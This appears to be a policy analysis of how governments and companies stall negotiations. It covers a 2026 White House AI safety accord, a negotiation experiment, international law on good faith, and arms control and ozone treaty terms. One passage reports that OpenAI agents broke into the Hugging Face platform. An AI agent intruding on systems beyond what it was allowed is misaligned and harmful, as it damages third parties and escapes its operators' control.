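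The Senate was already at a standstill before the accord, but the accord could still make a law less likely by giving legislators a reason to wait. Soon after the accord, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). When the government's new AI task force held its first official meeting in October, it gave itself 120 days to settle how to handle the technology but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

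Trump was the most open opponent of a federal law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump continues to oppose legislation and Congress remains deadlocked. Not all the signatories treated it as a substitute for law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, said it was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. Trump's adviser David Sacks, by contrast, treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The deadlock was also a disadvantage for the companies, because without the Senate draft, which would have overridden state AI laws, they still have to follow different rules in each state.

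*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

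These dates make the accord harder to use for delay, since anyone can check within weeks whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas the carmakers had ten years before their deadline. But the carmakers promised a result that outsiders could measure, while the AI companies have promised procedures. A company could meet every deadline and still give its auditor little access, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

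Legislators who wait to see whether the companies keep their promises by the deadlines will also have to start again with a new bill. Cruz had said that his committee could not take up the current one until the session between the November election and the arrival of the new Congress on 3 January.

Opinions differ on whether waiting is wise. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks. If the accord makes the companies safer, that will support Londono's view, but Maxwell and colleagues' theory suggests that the companies would have less reason to keep improving once the threat of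 a law had gone.

### What would prove that a company acted in bad faith

A company acts in bad faith if it makes a promise it does not intend to keep or gives a reason it knows is false. Openly opposing a rule, or asking for more time and giving the real reasons, is lobbying. Public records rarely show whether a company acted in bad faith, because an honest company can also miss a target.

A memo that describes a pledge as a way to avoid a law would not be enough to show bad faith, because the companies in Maxwell and colleagues' theory have that motive and still deliver what they offer. Stronger evidence would come from a company's plans at the time of the promise. If a carmaker in 1998 had planned its models on the assumption that it would miss its share of the 140-gram target under any likely conditions, the pledge would have been false from the start. For DuPont, useful evidence would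 include papers explaining why it cut its research and any private estimate of how soon substitutes could be ready. For the EU standards, the evidence would have to be instructions telling a company's delegates to prolong the drafting.

Internal company documents can reveal stalling, as they did in the American tobacco industry. In 1954 the cigarette companies promised in newspaper advertisements to cooperate closely with those protecting public health. Lawsuits later brought out their internal papers. In a 1972 memo, an official of the industry's lobby group described its approach over almost twenty years as "a holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

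Nothing comparable has emerged about the White House accord. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported on internal OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary, the company had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Executives had pressed for faster testing. The emails give reason to doubt that OpenAI will put safety ahead of speed, but they predate the accord, so they cannot show what the company intended when it signed. OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in, which could force it to disclose more.

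## Telling stalling from honest disagreement

Documents that show what a government or company intended usually come out years after the talks, if at all. A negotiator has to judge much sooner whether the other side is stalling, mostly from how it behaves. The experiment by Glozman and colleagues gives some idea of how well people can do this.

### What the false negotiators did differently

In each of the 19 pairs of students, one played the company and the other played the government agency. The company wanted a $400 million grant for its expansion and freedom to hire workers from anywhere. The agency wanted to pay less and have the company hire local people. Each pair negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week, and could also write to each other between sessions.

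An agreement earned each side 200 points, adjusted for its terms. Either side could instead break off and make a deal with someone else, worth 60 points at the start and one point less each minute. In ten pairs, the company earned nothing if time ran out without an agreement. In the other nine, the company did better by letting time run out, but its partner did not know this.

Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, but only two of the nine false pairs did. Of the other seven, five ran out of time and two ended when the government broke off the talks. The table shows how the company negotiators behaved.

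| Behaviour | False | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken to reply | 33 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time before the first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Made the first offer only when asked | 67% | 11% |
| Messages that dealt with the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Mentions of outside constraints | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Grant demanded towards the end | $333 million | $231 million |
| Used a representative who could not sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
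| Statements about wanting to cooperate | 5.4 | 2.2 |

The bad-faith negotiators made up most of their constraints, such as instructions from shareholders who weren't in the scenario. They opened with about the same demand for money as the sincere negotiators and raised the pressure only late in the talks, when the government had little left to gain by leaving. The two groups' final demands on the hiring rules did not clearly differ.

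Glozman and colleagues had also expected the false negotiators to cancel the second session more often, but one person in each group cancelled, which may have been because cancelling seemed too blatant. Partners of false negotiators asked more often for extra contact between sessions. The false negotiators agreed to every request to exchange emails but to none for another live chat, where they would have had less time to think.

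### Whether their partners noticed

The false negotiators' partners did not detect the insincerity. Asked afterwards how much the company had wanted to avoid an agreement, they gave an average of 2.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.0 among partners of sincere negotiators. The scores for whether the company had stalled for time were 3.4 and 3.0. Neither difference was statistically significant. The false negotiators admitted to stalling much more than the sincere ones did (3.9 against 1.7).

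The partners rated the false negotiators worse on all 14 questions about their manner and the feelings they aroused, such as frustration. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the questions overlapped. When the researchers combined the answers into three broader scores, none of the differences was statistically significant.

The five government negotiators who missed the signs of stalling and let time run out earned no points. They could have earned up to 60 by leaving early.

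Nine false negotiators are too few to give reliable percentages. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which count a difference only if it is in the predicted direction and so make a significant result easier to get. Under the more usual two-tailed test, the differences in relevant messages, invented constraints and friendly talk would still be significant, but those in average reply time, time to the first offer and final grant demand would not.

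Kang (2018) reports a later experiment, with more negotiations, that supports the main result. Sellers reached an agreement with sincere buyers about 60 percent of the time and with insincere buyers 9 to 16 percent of the time. The sellers' suspicion made no significant difference. The insincere buyers' stalling tactics included rambling and asking irrelevant questions.

The signs probably wouldn't work as well on diplomats. The sincere students could reply within seconds because they answered to nobody, whereas a sincere ambassador may wait weeks for instructions and have no authority to sign. Konovalov and Krajbich (2023), in *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings*, found that buyers took longer to reject an offer when they gave up more by rejecting it. This suggests that a slow refusal can even be encouraging, since it may come from someone who was close to accepting.

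The students also had only a week. Schwartz and Gilboa (2021) argue in *False Readiness* that in long conflicts, negotiating without wanting peace can be a strategy that lasts through several stages of talks. A government with years to spare has time to make offers and hold extra meetings, so it need not show the signs that gave the students away.

Glozman and colleagues recommend treating the signs as a "syndrome", in which no single behaviour proves bad faith but several together should cause concern. But the signs may share an innocent cause. A government whose ministries cannot agree will reply slowly, avoid concrete offers and send negotiators who cannot sign an agreement. Counting these as three independent signs of stalling would make it look far guiltier than it is.

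### What courts accept as proof

When states have agreed to negotiate, international law requires them to do so in good faith. To decide what counts as a breach, later courts have relied on a list in the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957). France wanted to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees to generate electricity. About 18,000 farmers in Spain used the river that the lake fed, and Spain argued that France could not start work without its agreement.

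The tribunal rejected this rule because it would have given Spain a veto over projects on French territory. But it held that the duty to negotiate is real, and that a state could face sanctions for breaking off talks without justification, causing "abnormal delays", ignoring agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

The award does not define a normal delay, though much depends on it. It also offers little protection against a state that is developing a weapon while it talks. France did not need an agreement before building, and a duty to negotiate over a weapon does not by itself oblige any state to stop work on it.

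In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice ruled that states must do more than go through "a formal process of negotiation". Under the ruling, as published by Trans-Lex, negotiations must be "meaningful", which they are not when either side insists on its position "without contemplating any modification of it". This test catches open stubbornness better than skilful stalling. A government that is stalling could pass by making small concessions and talking warmly about cooperation, while an honest government with one fixed demand might fail.

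The International Court of Justice had to apply the test when Greece accused Macedonia of bad faith. In 1995 the two countries had agreed to keep negotiating about the name "Republic of Macedonia", which Greece rejected. *Application of Interim Accord* (2011) records that leaders on both sides had made inflexible public statements. But the United Nations mediator thought both were negotiating in earnest in early 2008, and Macedonia was willing to put the mediator's compromise name to a referendum, though Greece turned that name down.

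The judges found that Greece had not proved its charge of bad faith, and that 16 years without agreement did not prove it either. The two governments agreed on the name "North Macedonia" in 2018.

The Court took its standard of proof from a 1925 arbitration between Chile and Peru. Circumstantial evidence may be enough, but it must be "clear and convincing evidence which compels such a conclusion". One reason for this high standard is that a finding of bad faith could release the other party from its own obligations. Otherwise, a government could escape an agreement just by accusing its partner of stalling.

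### The case against the nuclear powers

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits its members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) interpreted this as a duty to achieve a result as well as to negotiate. Its judges all agreed that states must "bring to a conclusion" talks leading to nuclear disarmament. Under that interpretation, sincere talks that never reached a result would not be enough. But advisory opinions do not bind states, and the judges set no deadline.

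In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, seeking to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (ILA Reporter, 2017) explains that only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went further, because the other six states did not accept the Court's jurisdiction. India and Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the Marshall Islands had to argue that the duty had become part of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

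The Marshall Islands accused Britain of declining to cooperate with disarmament initiatives, failing to start negotiations, and replacing and modernising its nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice never decided whether this amounted to bad faith. The judges split eight to eight on 5 October 2016, and the president's casting vote ended the case on the ground that the two countries had no legal dispute when it began.

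According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), a dispute existed only if Britain knew, or could not have failed to know, that the Marshall Islands was accusing it of a breach. In 2013 the islands' foreign minister had only urged nuclear states to do more. At a conference in February 2014, which Britain did not attend, the Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations, but it did not describe what Britain had done wrong. The Court dismissed this case and those against India and Pakistan on the same day for the same reason.

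The Court's vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, rejected this "awareness" test and thought a dispute with Britain had existed. According to *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, he agreed that there was none with India or Pakistan because both had consistently supported disarmament. Although statements and votes are reasonable evidence of whether two governments disagree, they are poor evidence of what a government is doing. India and Pakistan, for example, were both enlarging their arsenals at the time.

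### Evidence from outside the talks

A staller can easily copy most of what a sincere negotiator does at the table. Building a plant or buying equipment is expensive, and a government has less reason to pay for it if it expects to sign a deal that would make it useless. North Korea's centrifuge purchases were therefore better evidence of its plans than its diplomats' statements. The same was true of the Soviet preparations for the nuclear tests of September 1961.

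A sincere government might also keep a test site in repair, or make similar preparations, as a precaution. The strongest sign of stalling is activity that makes sense only if the talks fail, such as moving a bomb to the site for a test next month.

A sudden burst of work is harder to interpret. The three nuclear powers hurried through tests in the autumn of 1958 and then stopped for nearly three years, so a rush can also come just before a real halt.

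A government can also get evidence of whether its counterpart is stalling by proposing an interim freeze. In the earlier model, a government gains 0.5 points a month from development. If it is sincere and expects to sign in three months, a complete freeze would make it give up 1.5 points of progress. It would miss that progress only if the talks failed, so if it puts the chance of failure at 20 percent, its expected loss is 0.3 points. A staller that hoped to use up 12 months would lose all 6 points, so it has much more reason to refuse.

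Honest governments sometimes refuse a freeze too. They may be behind and fear that a freeze will make the gap permanent. Pakistan's objection to a ban on producing bomb material is similar. Or they may suspect that the other side will never let the freeze end, as Iran said of the Europeans in 2005. Some proposals are also meant to be refused, as critics suspected of the American demand for inspections in 1984. Refusing a freeze is good evidence of stalling only when a sincere party would lose little by accepting it, which usually means that the freeze is short, applies to both sides and leaves neither far behind.

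Accepting a freeze is weaker evidence of good faith if important work falls outside it. Iran, for example, stopped running centrifuges in 2003 but kept building the plant at Isfahan.

### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other side is stalling. It then notices that the other side makes no offer until asked. In the student experiment, 67 percent of false negotiators and 11 percent of sincere ones did this, so the behavior was about six times as common among the false ones.

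Out of 100 such partners, 20 would be stalling, and about 13 of those would show the sign. About 9 of the 80 sincere partners would show it too. So of the 22 partners who waited to be asked, 13 would be stalling, or about 60 percent. Under this calculation, known as Bayes' rule, the government's estimate that a partner is stalling triples from 20 to about 60 percent when it sees the sign, but about four in ten partners who show the sign are sincere.

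If diplomats are more cautious than students, the sign is weaker evidence of stalling. If 40 percent of sincere governments waited to be asked, the chance that a government showing the sign is stalling would be only 29 percent.

Whether a 60 percent chance of stalling justifies walking out depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose staying with a staller does 6 points of harm, because the rival gains a year of development, and walking out on a sincere partner does 10, because a good agreement is lost. If the government left all 22 partners who showed the sign, it would avoid about 80 points of harm from the stallers but cause about 89 by abandoning the sincere partners. With these values, it should leave only when the chance of stalling is above 62.5 percent.

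The government could propose a freeze that imposes little burden before deciding. Suppose 80 percent of stallers but only 20 percent of sincere partners would refuse it. The table shows both steps for one partner.

| What the government has seen | Chance of stalling | Expected loss from staying | Expected loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| Partner waits to be asked for an offer | 60% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
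| Partner then refuses the freeze | 86% | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Partner then accepts the freeze | 27% | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The choice between staying and leaving was nearly even before the proposal, but it becomes clear once the partner accepts or refuses. If the partner accepts, the loss from staying would be even smaller than the table shows, because the freeze limits what a staller can gain.

The calculation treats the two signs as independent. But objections from its generals might lead a divided government both to wait to be asked and to refuse a freeze, in which case 86 percent would be too high.

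Staying in talks with a stalling rival can also do more harm than walking out on an honest one. If the rival is a year from a weapon that would be very hard to answer, staying while it stalls might do 30 points of harm instead of 6, and the government should leave once the chance of stalling passes 25 percent. It could also protect itself without leaving, by restoring its own readiness while it keeps talking. The United States neglected its readiness in June 1961, when it disbanded its Pacific test force. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, this precaution does far less harm than losing a treaty, so it can be justified on much weaker evidence than a court would require.

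Officials who see the same behavior may still disagree about whether a partner is stalling because they start from different beliefs. After seeing the partner wait to be asked, an official who initially put the chance of stalling at 50 percent would raise it to 86 percent, while one who started at 5 percent would raise it to 24 percent.

Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that political leaders tend to rely on vivid information, such as their impressions from meeting a rival's leaders, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the rival's military forces. A president who has just had a friendly summit and an analyst who has just counted new missiles could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same government.

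## Agreement terms that make delay unprofitable

A negotiator who cannot tell whether the other side is stalling can still choose terms that suit a sincere partner but leave a staller little to gain. During the talks, these terms can slow the disputed work or penalize delay. In the final agreement, they can make it harder for a state to sign in bad faith, stay out of the agreement, or withdraw once a weapon is ready.

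### A freeze while the talks go on

On 24 November 2013 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear work while it negotiated a longer deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Under the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013), it stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent for six months, opened no new enrichment sites and installed no more centrifuges. It could build centrifuges only to replace damaged ones. This would prevent Iran from stockpiling them during the six months, according to a White House fact sheet published by the American Presidency Project.

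Iran even reversed part of its programme. When the freeze took effect in January 2014, Iran had 209 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. With further enrichment, 240 to 250 kilograms would have been enough for a bomb. By late July, Iran had diluted half of the stock and begun converting the rest into powder for reactor fuel. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants.

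Unlike the 2003 agreement, which had let Iran keep building at Isfahan, the 2013 deal named the plants it covered and set limits for each, so there was less to argue about. But it let Iran continue its research, and Iran kept testing advanced centrifuges. In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new model. Iran said the deal allowed this, American officials called the point ambiguous, and Iran agreed to stop. The freeze therefore reduced Iran's monthly gain from delay (g in the earlier model) much more for uranium than for centrifuge design.

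A freeze can also favor the side that is ahead. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) recounts that in 1980 the Soviet Union proposed freezing the number of medium-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union would have kept the missiles it had already deployed, while the United States would have cancelled those it was about to send. A government in that position could propose a freeze and then stall, because the freeze already gives it what it wants.

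In 2005, Iran accused the Europeans of using nuclear talks to buy time. The 2013 deal reduced the risk of this because its freeze on parts of Iran's nuclear program ended after six months unless both sides renewed it, and because the parties agreed in advance that a final settlement would include some enrichment in Iran.

In return for the freeze, Iran could keep selling about a million barrels of oil a day and recover some of its money held abroad. Such relief rewards a government for staying in talks, so too much of it makes stalling attractive again. In the earlier example, agreeing was worth 10 points, and a freeze that halved the monthly gain reduced the value of stalling to 8.2. Relief worth 0.1 points a month would raise that value to 9.4 over a year, still less than agreeing. Relief worth 0.2 points a month would raise it to 10.6, and the government would stall. The six powers kept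 most of their oil and financial sanctions in place, so Iran still had a strong reason to seek a final deal.

### Deadlines and the price of extra time

The parties aimed to finish the final agreement within a year. They missed that target, extending the talks in July and November 2014 and reaching agreement in July 2015. If the talks had ended automatically after a year, the parties would probably not have reached an agreement.

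A sincere government may need longer than planned to settle technical details or win over its generals, so allowing extensions in return for new concessions does less damage than setting a fixed end date. Both sides took on new commitments each time they extended the Iranian talks. If a government has to give up a little more of its stockpile for every extra three months, it can still finish a deal it wants, but it gains less from delaying.

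A deadline also has little effect if enforcing it would harm the side that set it. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire in February 2021, and President Biden agreed to extend it for five years without conditions. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official writing for CSBA, an American defence research group, noted that some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about other weapons. That would have put more pressure on Russia, but if Russia had refused, the United States would have had to back down or lose the treaty's limits.

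In 1979, NATO decided to place new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on them. It carried out this threat in 1983. When the first missiles arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out, and talks on long-range weapons stopped as well. Negotiations resumed in March 1985. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

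Supporters of the deployment say it forced the Soviet Union to agree. Woolf doubts this, because the Soviets first responded by leaving the talks, and progress came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power and set out to reduce the burden of military spending. The missiles may still have given Gorbachev something to bargain for. Either way, the Soviet Union could not have prevented the deployment by prolonging the talks, because NATO had not put it off until the talks ended.

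### Pressure and readiness before signature

A freeze applies only while a government stays in the talks, but sanctions can continue after it leaves. Suppose the earlier example has no freeze, but sanctions take away 0.2 points a month. Over a year, they reduce the value of stalling from 11.2 points to 8.8 and the value of leaving from 9 to 6.6. Agreeing is still worth 10 if the sanctions end at signature, so it becomes the best option. If they were lifted at the start of the talks, stalling would again be worth more than agreeing.

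The historical evidence that pressure works is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. American defence spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986, and many people later credited this with producing START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. But Woolf points out that the START talks made no progress while the budgets were rising. The talks took nine years, partly because negotiators had to work out how to count each new American weapon.

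New pressure can also ruin sincere talks. A leader who wants a deal must persuade opponents at home that negotiation brings benefits, and fresh sanctions or an attack help those opponents. Under the 2013 deal, the six powers left most existing sanctions in place, which kept Iran under pressure to finish, but promised not to add nuclear-related ones during the talks.

Readiness, which the United States made a safeguard in 1963, carries less risk of this kind because it does no direct harm to the other side. It also reduces the value of any lead a stalling party builds. But it is expensive, and a rival may mistake it for preparation to break out of the agreement. It therefore works best if each side tells the other in advance what it will maintain.

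### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors who can arrive at short notice make a secret programme much riskier. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that governments often refuse such inspections for fear that the inspectors will also learn other things, such as where an enemy could strike.

In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can respond with force or by arming too. Leaving out the discount on future gains, and using simpler letters, the first state keeps the agreement if:

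(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the reward for compliance, which a cheater loses if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds and others see the weapon. G is what the cheater would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose p is 0.1, R is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. Cheating is then worth 4 points before subtracting any lost reward, and inspectors need at least a 33 percent chance of detecting it to deter it. If the weapon is worth 80 points instead of 50, they need at least a 67 percent chance. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of detection would expose the state's defences so badly that its rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible only in the first case.

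In Coe and Vaynman's full model, the two states could always make a deal if inspection revealed nothing of military use, even if one of them could quickly build a decisive weapon. However, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker that knows what the other stands to gain. Real governments are often divided and misjudge each other.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to want access, because that agency had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United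 States invaded in 2003.

Iran makes a similar argument today. It has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. In November 2026 it said nobody could guarantee that the inspectors' findings "would not be used for further attacks", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The United States and three European governments called this "stonewalling". Iran's fear is reasonable after two rounds of attacks, but a government hiding enriched uranium would make the same argument.

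Negotiators can sometimes reduce what an inspection reveals. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round, it proposed continuous checks at a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had decided that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country. The two governments reached a treaty by accepting less certainty.

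A trusted third party could also inspect and report only whether a state had complied. This would not reassure Iran, which complains that whatever the IAEA learns will reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board.

### Benefits in instalments

A state that receives all of a deal's benefits at signature can cheat and keep them. If the other parties instead deliver the benefits in four equal instalments, each after inspectors confirm a step, a state that stops after the first step keeps only a quarter of them.

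The 2013 nuclear deal with Iran partly made delay unprofitable. Iran received about $4.2 billion of its frozen oil money over the first six months, and some of the payments depended on its progress in diluting uranium. The payments were small compared with what Iran was losing through the remaining sanctions, so collecting them was a poor substitute for a final agreement.

Instalments also protect the state that is disarming, as long as each of its steps brings a prompt reward. North Korea froze its reactor at once in 1994, but the power reactors it was promised were years behind schedule when the agreement collapsed. A side that has to wait much longer than the other for its main benefit will suspect the other of stalling. The order of the steps matters too, because a state can resume a payment or reimpose a suspended sanction more easily than it can rebuild a destroyed weapon.

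### Snapback and its use in 2025

The final agreement with Iran, reached in July 2015, limited its enrichment in return for the lifting of sanctions. Russia and China can normally veto UN sanctions, so the negotiators required a vote to keep the sanctions lifted rather than to reimpose them. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the Security Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping them lifted, or they returned automatically. If no member proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to do so, according to a text published by the Jewish Virtual Library. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution.

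In the earlier model, snapback raises the chance of a penalty (q) because one accuser can trigger it, but this also makes it easier to abuse. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The mechanism gave Iran no comparable way to penalise the United States. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the country had already left the deal.

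Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so would expire in October, so they had to decide whether to use it, as the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains. They offered to extend that deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. They later said that Iran "did not engage seriously", while Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said it had shown good faith with workable proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The United States and Israel had bombed Iran two months before the three countries triggered snapback, so Iran's reluctance does not prove that it was stalling.

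Only four of the Council's 15 members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned eight days later. Russia argued that the Europeans could not use the mechanism while failing to meet their own obligations, and Britain called its use "entirely legal", according to UN News (2025). The procedure brought back the sanctions as designed, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's programme. Iran responded by suspending a recent inspection agreement with the IAEA.

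Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could obstruct enforcement. An expert panel was supposed to report violations, but the Council had to appoint its members by consensus and never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia claimed that the legal basis for the sanctions had expired the previous October (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). A stronger version of snapback would also restore the monitoring body automatically, with its members named in advance.

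Automatic penalties still need someone willing to trigger them. NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington seldom acts on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The end of the INF Treaty partly supports this. According to Edelman, Russia apparently decided around 2008 to develop a banned missile. The United States spent more than five years pressing Russia to comply, and Russia responded with accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

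### Trade limits and targets that members can tighten

A state can avoid an agreement's limits by not joining. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals penalized this with trade restrictions. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later restricted exports to those countries and trade with them in products such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. These terms lower the value of the fallback in the earlier model.

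By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its limits on trade with non-members probably helped, especially with countries such as South Korea that exported many appliances. But China and India joined only after the members created a fund in 1990 to help developing countries switch to substitutes, and DuPont and other large producers had their own reasons to support a ban. We can't tell how many countries would have joined without the trade limits.

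The same approach would have less effect on a state that makes a weapon for its own use. It could still work if the state depends on foreign equipment or materials and the main suppliers belong to the agreement.

The Montreal Protocol also made it less useful to argue that the science was unsettled. The first version required members only to halve their use of CFCs. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds everyone without further ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because each country has to ratify the amendment. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 wealthier countries brought their date forward to 1996. Governments could therefore accept a modest treaty early and strengthen it as the evidence improved.

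Adjustable terms can discourage a cautious government from signing, because it does not know what it will have to accept later. They also do not prevent cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the emissions by measuring the air, which would not reveal most secret weapons work.

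Weapons treaties need a similar way to keep up with new designs. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can change its lists without a full amendment. They added the Novichok agents 13 months after the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed the change in October 2018. That was quick for diplomacy, but an updatable list helps only after other governments learn what belongs on it. A treaty should therefore also include a general ban like the Convention's.

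### Notice before leaving

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 percent of a random sample of international agreements had withdrawal clauses, which let a state leave. Nineteen percent had escape clauses, which let a member suspend its obligations without leaving, and some agreements had both. Only about 6 percent had neither clause nor a time limit. Koremenos argues that details such as notice periods are there to stop states from using this flexibility opportunistically.

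In an earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos found that states are more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they are less certain how it will affect them. Negotiators should therefore expect demands for time limits in agreements on a fast-changing technology. The danger is that a government can sign, prepare quietly and wait for the agreement to expire.

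A notice period gives the other members time to respond to a departure. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that states are more likely to sign environmental treaties with relatively long notice periods. A long period keeps a state from leaving quickly, but it also protects that state from a sudden exit by others.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice of withdrawal. Its members could count one another's battleships without inspectors. Japan wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States, and in December 1934 it gave notice. This ended the treaty for everyone on 31 December 1936.

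Japan used the notice period to design the battleship Yamato, far larger than the treaty allowed, but its rivals used the time too. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended, and the United States started one that October. Japan began the Yamato in November. The notice period denied Japan a head start, though it did not prevent an arms race. Japan's main advantage came from hiding the ship's true size behind screens.

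The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea showed how a state can get around such a requirement. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it said that it had only one day left to serve. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some members still do not recognise the withdrawal. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring a state that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

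The notice period for withdrawal should be at least as long as the other members need to respond. Two years was enough for battleships because building one took longer. Three months may be far too short for a state that has to rebuild a weapons programme, unless it has maintained its readiness. A state that plans to cheat may not give notice, so a long notice period is no substitute for inspection.

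### Which terms answer which tactics

The ratings in the table depend on how directly real cases have tested each term.

| Delay tactic | Terms that answer it | Effect on the staller | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the technology during talks | Verified interim freeze, backed by readiness | Gains less each month | Fairly strong: Iran's most sensitive uranium stock shrank in 2014, though research continued |
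| Staying in talks to escape sanctions | Existing sanctions until signature, with limited interim relief | Pays for delay, whether it stays or leaves | Mixed: the talks with Iran succeeded, but Cold War cases are disputed |
| Prolonging the talks | Deadlines with a price for each extension | Has less time, or pays more for it | Weak: few cases, and a fixed end date could have prevented the 2015 deal |
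| Signing, collecting the benefits and cheating | Short-notice inspections and benefits in instalments | Faces a higher risk of exposure and collects less before it performs | Moderate: inspections worked for the INF Treaty but failed in Iraq, where they threatened the government |
| Relying on allies to block penalties | Snapback, with automatic monitoring | Cannot count on a veto | Strong for restoring sanctions, weak for enforcing them or changing behaviour |
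| Staying outside the agreement | Trade limits on non-members | Has a worse fallback | Moderate for CFCs, little for weapons |
| Arguing that the science or definitions are unsettled | Adjustable targets and updatable lists | Gains less by holding out for exact terms | Strong for CFCs, moderate for chemical weapons |
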